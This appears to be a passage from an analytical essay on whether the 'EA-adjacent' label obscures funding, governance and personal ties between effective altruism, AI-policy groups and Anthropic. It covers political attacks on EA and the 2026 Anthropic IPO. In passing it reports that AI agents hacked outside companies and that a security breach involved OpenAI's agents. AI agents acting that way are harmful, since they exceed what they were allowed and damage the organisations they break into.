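Also in November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, writes that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced more than $1 billion of funding to a small circle of EA donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Sacks called this "propaganda money". As evidence of its effect, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

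The polling can't support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in far more than their exposure to Open Philanthropy's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the dangers the billionaires talked about. This was a good reply in 2025 but is weaker now. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, so people had reasons to worry that did not depend on any donor.

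Adelstein also objected to judging an idea by its backers. If some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, he said, that "isn't an argument against it". This usual objection to guilt by association works well against Sacks, who used the donors to dismiss the fear, but not against Skaggs and Stretton. They were asking whether congressional staff had a conflict of interest, and who pays the staff matters to that question even if everything the staff believe about AI is true.

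The attacks intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a new push for AI legislation. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, who was no longer the AI czar but still advised Trump, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks also repeated his phrase about the industrial complex, and Scribner reports that he applied it to organisations linked to EA. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax".

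Pentagon officials attacked the movement by name. Besides the post about "Americanism", Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused EA of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called its ideology "dangerous". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy". A person's exact tie to EA hardly mattered for this purpose. Nolan and Forlini think that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI. They note that its members are mostly left-leaning, male, white and highly educated, which makes them easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite.

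A memo that circulated inside the White House later that month made the caricature explicit. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families", and named Dario Amodei of Anthropic as one of the people who had built the EA network. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". The adviser did not directly tie these subjects to Amodei, but readers could easily attribute such views to him, even though the memo's only evidence that he held them was his connections.

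Some of the hostility came from a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

In November, an AFP report published by eNCA gave the document a grander label, calling it "a White House memo". AFP also collected insults from that autumn, including "wacky cult" from the *New York Post* and "The AI Doomsday Cartel" from the *Daily Caller*, and asked people in the movement to respond. Zachary Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely, and that EA should explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to open up, and thought it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, was glad that EA had no leader, even if that meant its story sometimes went untold.

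Another of AFP's interviewees, Shanil Wijesinghe, described EA as "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If so, having a former employer or a donor in EA is a poor reason to call someone an effective altruist. But these answers mostly concern EA's beliefs. Critics such as Stretton had asked what it funds, and answering them requires a list of grants.

### What the Stanford Review inferred

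*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Much of the article's argument concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Wang connects both to EA, mainly through Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

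| Link in the article | Kind of tie | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 | Participation | An interest in EA; a critic could have an account too |
| Hedley spoke at EA Global in 2016 | Participation | Real involvement, ten years before the letter |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | Employment | Recent work for a group that had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund |
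| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute | Employment and money | Work for a group that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving |
| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | Employment | A tie to EA only if the institute has one |
| Adler gave to a political committee that Anthropic mostly funds, through another group | Money | Support for the same political cause as Anthropic |
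| Two of Encode's donors have ties to EA | Money | Some shared funding |

Hedley spoke at EA's main conference and later helped to run Longview, a philanthropy close to the movement, so "EA-linked" would be fair. The detail about the FTX grant brings in Bankman-Fried's name but doesn't strengthen that link. FTX failed more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview, so the grant must have been made even earlier.

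The case for calling Adler an effective altruist is much weaker. Wang describes Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, as a "fellow effective altruist", but neither gives evidence for this nor quotes Crawford on the subject, although the claims about Hedley come with links. Crawford's field is progress studies, which the EA Forum's topic entry lists among the communities *adjacent* to effective altruism. A person can belong to both, but founding a progress studies institute is not evidence of being an effective altruist. Wang's use of "fellow" also implies that Adler is one, apparently because he once worked for Crawford. Adler's donation doesn't strengthen the case, because it connects him with Anthropic, whose own relation to EA is in dispute.

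Even if every link were solid, the links would not show premeditation. Funders look for people who already share their concerns, so people with the same funders will often agree without having planned anything together. Showing coordination would require evidence of what these people arranged with each other, such as messages, meetings or instructions attached to a grant. Wang quotes an acknowledgement of the organisers' support for the letter, so that support was not secret. Nobody has examined what most of the 1,300 signatories think of EA.

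### Rao's "EA formation"

In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) uses "EA formation" for a larger network that includes EA in the narrow sense, along with philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, existential-risk research, AI safety and governance, and parts of the AI industry. Rao argues that the boundaries are so porous that disputes about membership soon become "scholastic". He looks instead at who "has been formed by" a recognisable set of ideas and methods and acts on them.

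Rao writes as someone close to the movement but outside it. He has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years, has friends among them, and once found his blog labelled "postrationalist" on Scott Alexander's map of the internet. He thinks people in the movement are good at attaching probabilities to their conclusions but bad at doubting the framework that produces them, including its assumptions about what has value and who gets to set priorities. This matters more because they also direct careers and large sums of money.

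"EA formation" works better than "effective altruist" for this kind of criticism, because Rao does not need to show that Adler or Crawford is a member, and nobody can escape the criticism by declining the name. But the term is hard to test. While a grant or a job leaves a record, there is no obvious way to show that EA did *not* form somebody's thinking, particularly in AI safety, where its ideas are common. Rao also uses the term as a new name for the rationalist community, even though a donor to malaria charities may never have read LessWrong. The term suits a claim about shared habits of thought, but a reporter who wants to say that someone took the movement's money or helped to organise a campaign still has to name the person and document the connection.

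## Does the label hide money and personal ties?

People who think vague labels conceal something usually have Anthropic in mind. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of the early staff came from the AI-safety community and many came from effective altruism.

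When *Wired* asked about the connection in March 2025, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She said she did not identify with "that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Neither said "EA-adjacent", but their answers placed Anthropic about as far from EA as that phrase suggests.

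On 30 March, burner2 responded on the EA Forum with a list of Anthropic's connections to the movement. The connections differ greatly in kind, and some have since lapsed.

### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and worked as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. This is good evidence that both took part in EA early on, but weaker evidence of what either believes now.

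The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. In 2025 burner2 could say only that they had "apparently" made this promise, because they had mentioned it in passing. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the promise was in the company's filing for its stock-market listing, which called it voluntary and revocable. Giving on that scale is in the spirit of EA, though none of the money has to go to EA's preferred causes.

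Three of EA's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in 2024. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists Amazon and Google as now among the largest outside shareholders, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock.

The ties have changed most at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The three trustees burner2 named in March 2025 all had some connection to EA. Zachary Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran a charity that GiveWell had long funded. Robinson and Bahl left in January 2026, when the law professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. In July the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Quartz listed the other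 members then as Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert. Cuéllar has since stepped down to join Anthropic.

The Trust also has less power than its majority on the board suggests. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anyone worried about EA's influence over Anthropic would now learn more from studying the founders than the trustees.

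Ties among Anthropic's staff are harder to check. burner2 wrote that many early and senior employees identified as effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations, but gave no count. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, so its early staff are a small minority, but people still join from the movement. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

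Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that Anthropic had not announced the hire, although he had updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the chair of its board. He therefore helps write safety policy for a company that his wife helps run, which is a conflict of interest regardless of any connection either of them has to EA.

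The weakest items on burner2's list are resemblances between Anthropic and EA. Anthropic had hired someone to lead work on "model welfare", the question of whether AI systems can be harmed, which few people outside EA discuss. One of Anthropic's stated values was to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". An effective altruist might have written that, but so might almost any technology company.

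### Did the answers mislead?

burner2 thought it was fine for the Amodeis not to identify with EA, and did not expect Anthropic to call itself an EA organisation. The complaint was that they had suggested there were no strong ties, when they could have said that EA principles motivate many people at the company. Because the facts were so easy to verify, the evasion made burner2 less confident that Anthropic would be honest when more was at stake.

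Another reader, Nick Laing, accepted Daniela Amodei's statement that she did not identify with the term. But given her marriage to Karnofsky, he found it hard to see "not the expert" as anything but a lie, and he asked how the term could be outdated when institutions Karnofsky had founded were still thriving. "Lie" is too harsh, since someone can know a great deal about a subject without claiming to be the expert on it. Laing's objection to "outdated" is stronger, since people on the EA Forum were still using the term to argue about her remark.

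An Anthropic employee who posts as RavenclawPrefect and identifies as an effective altruist gave a partial defence, more of the speakers than of their answers. The employee thought the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture of Anthropic when taken in isolation", would not have said them, and wanted the company to be less evasive. But the employee also argued that it is very difficult to look good when a journalist searches your public statements for the most damning ones, and found many of the Forum's comments uncharitable. The employee described Anthropic as vastly more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company and vastly less so than actual EA organisations.

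RavenclawPrefect also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic came from people associated with EA. Opposition has grown since then. More than 100 people, including former employee Jacob Coxon, protested outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led a public statement against the company's risk-taking the day before, and that more than 1,000 people have now signed it. Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

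Not all of these critics are effective altruists, and Adler has little connection to EA. Even if they all were, their opposition would show only that the movement is divided about Anthropic. It would not weaken the company's ties to EA, since people often quarrel with organisations that their friends and former colleagues run.

A better defence is that someone can decline a label without denying a tie. This covers Daniela Amodei's remark that she did not identify with the terminology, which even her critics accepted. It works less well for Askell's remark, which was about the organisation. Someone who read in *Wired* that EA was not "a theme" at Anthropic would have been surprised to learn that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then an Anthropic trustee.

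In a later profile of the company, Daniela Amodei gave a softer answer, comparing herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but have no political affiliation. Some EA Forum readers found this warmer and more accurate than the *Wired* answers, while others thought only the public relations had improved.

The comparison suits Daniela Amodei better than her brother. Someone who had signed a party's public pledge and advised its main funder could hardly claim never to have been affiliated with it, though they could say they had since left. The profile noted that neither sibling had ever publicly embraced the EA label, but Dario Amodei's more recent denial of any link, which AFP reported, is harder to defend. His signature on the pledge contradicts it, unless he meant only that he is not a member.

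### Who gains if Anthropic does well?

A week after burner2's post, some readers shifted from discussing honesty to discussing money. Ozzie Gooen guessed that "EA-aligned" shareholders might own $5 billion to $30 billion of Anthropic, or more, and could have more power than the rest of EA combined. A reader called Jason replied that this gave the movement a conflict of interest. Its members believe their allies hold vast wealth in one company, and hope those allies will spend it on the movement's goals.

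Jason thought this could affect what people in EA say about AI. They might go easy on Anthropic, be extra hard on OpenAI or skew their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Even without pressure, a researcher might hold back a criticism because a funder might mind. Outsiders who know about the money would then reasonably discount the movement's advice, and EA would have to prove that the money had not influenced its proposals, which is hard in such a technical field. Jason also did not consider EA a credible judge of cryptocurrency or of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, but those subjects are far less central to the movement's work than AI policy. As a partial remedy, he suggested a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who decide on grants.

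The argument does not depend on what anyone calls themselves. An analyst who dislikes EA may work for a group that hopes for a donation from Anthropic's founders, and a committed effective altruist who works on malaria may have no financial interest in AI. Asking both whether they are "EA-adjacent" would direct suspicion at the malaria worker instead of the analyst.

When Jason wrote this, Anthropic was a private company and most of the wealth was on paper. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the value of the founders' promise at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

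For comparison, Pirate Wires puts the total spending of six EA-aligned grant-makers in 2025 at $1.25 billion. The founders could double that with just over 1% of what they have promised. The promise is worth less when the share price falls. By the end of November Anthropic's market value had fallen towards $1 trillion, at which the promised shares would be worth about $75 billion. A charity that hopes to receive some of the shares has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

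Nobody knows how much of the money will reach the movement. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its listing to send the movement billions. Pollard is more cautious, reporting that the new donors' priorities are still in question. But the conflict of interest begins as soon as people expect the money, and they clearly do. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) described the field as waiting for the listings.

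Stan's example is Redwood Research, an AI-safety non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in OpenAI's chief rival. That link does not show that Redwood treated OpenAI unfairly, and Coefficient Giving reportedly once funded OpenAI. But someone deciding how far to trust the investigation would want to know about both connections.

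Carlsmith's announcement is a good example of individual disclosure. He told readers that he would receive Anthropic shares and already owned other stocks that rise and fall with the AI industry. He planned to remain financially comfortable if they lost value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader asked why he was taking shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The question is fair, because disclosure lets others discount his judgement but doesn't remove the incentive.

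Anthropic has a stricter rule for its trustees, none of whom owns shares in the company, according to Quartz. Trustees can still have other interests in the company's success. Until January 2026, one trustee also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the effective altruism movement stood to benefit from donations by Anthropic's founders and staff.

On the day of the listing, the online magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams thinks effective altruists have become too entangled with the companies, and too comfortable with the idea of AI taking over from humanity, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Most critics of these ties instead accuse EA of steering the companies. On Williams's view, the ties matter most to people who rely on EA for independent criticism of AI companies. The harshest critics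 of Anthropic within EA seem to be an exception, though some of them may also need funding from people who own its shares.

### Describing Anthropic without the label

Suppose a newspaper calls Anthropic "an EA-adjacent AI company". The reader learns that the company is somehow close to the movement and, if the writer chose the word carefully, that it does not claim to belong. The newspaper could instead have written:

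Anthropic's chief executive was among the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Three major EA donors invested in the company early on. In January 2025 it hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee until January 2026. The founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, but they can change their minds.

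This version shows that the ties have changed. "EA-adjacent" was as true of Anthropic in March 2025, when the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee, as it is in December 2026, when he no longer is. The dates also show that the money has begun to change direction. EA donors helped fund Anthropic at the start, and EA charities now hope for donations from its founders and staff.

Anthropic could also correct the longer version. If Karnofsky left or the founders withdrew their promise, a sentence would become false and the newspaper would have to change it. However, readers wouldn't learn from it what anyone at Anthropic believes or whether EA's ideas shape Claude.

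### What "hiding" could mean

Critics on both the left and the right describe EA's influence as concealed. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (February 2026), Orlowski wrote that it had been "previously kept well hidden". Sankar called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). Yet burner2 had compiled the list almost eleven months before Orlowski wrote, mostly from public information such as pledges, a blog post, a podcast and the names of the trustees. In April 2025, a few weeks after the *Wired* article, the co-founder Jared Kaplan told an audience that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, had discussed on a car journey which charitable causes could do the most good.

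The charge mostly fails if "hiding" means keeping the facts secret. Karnofsky's hiring comes closest to a secret, because the company did not announce it, but the company confirmed it when *Fortune* asked. The charge is more reasonable if "hiding" means failing to mention known facts to someone who has asked about them. A *Wired* reader who had never heard of Giving What We Can would not have known to look for Dario Amodei's name among its early signatories.

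Some critics use the word so loosely that no employee could prove them wrong. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) writes that Anthropic's newly rich staff include open effective altruists, others "hiding in plain sight" and some who are "at least EA-curious". An employee who denied being an effective altruist could then be counted among those hiding it.

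People also shouldn't have to disclose everything. In the discussion under burner2's post, some readers used details from Daniela Amodei's private life against her, which Ben West thought would strike most people as a low blow. He said that several people he had wanted to hire for leadership positions in EA had declined for fear of similar treatment. Henry Stanley replied that the public has a clear interest in the affiliations of people who run leading AI companies. Both points are reasonable, and a conflict-of-interest test can accommodate them. Under that test, Karnofsky's marriage should be disclosed because it connects two people with authority over the same company, but most of the couple's private life can stay private.

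Donations that haven't been made yet are much harder to look up. No public list shows which AI-policy groups have asked Anthropic's founders or employees for donations, or which expect to receive them when staff can sell their shares in spring 2027. The groups could publish that information whether or not they consider themselves part of EA.
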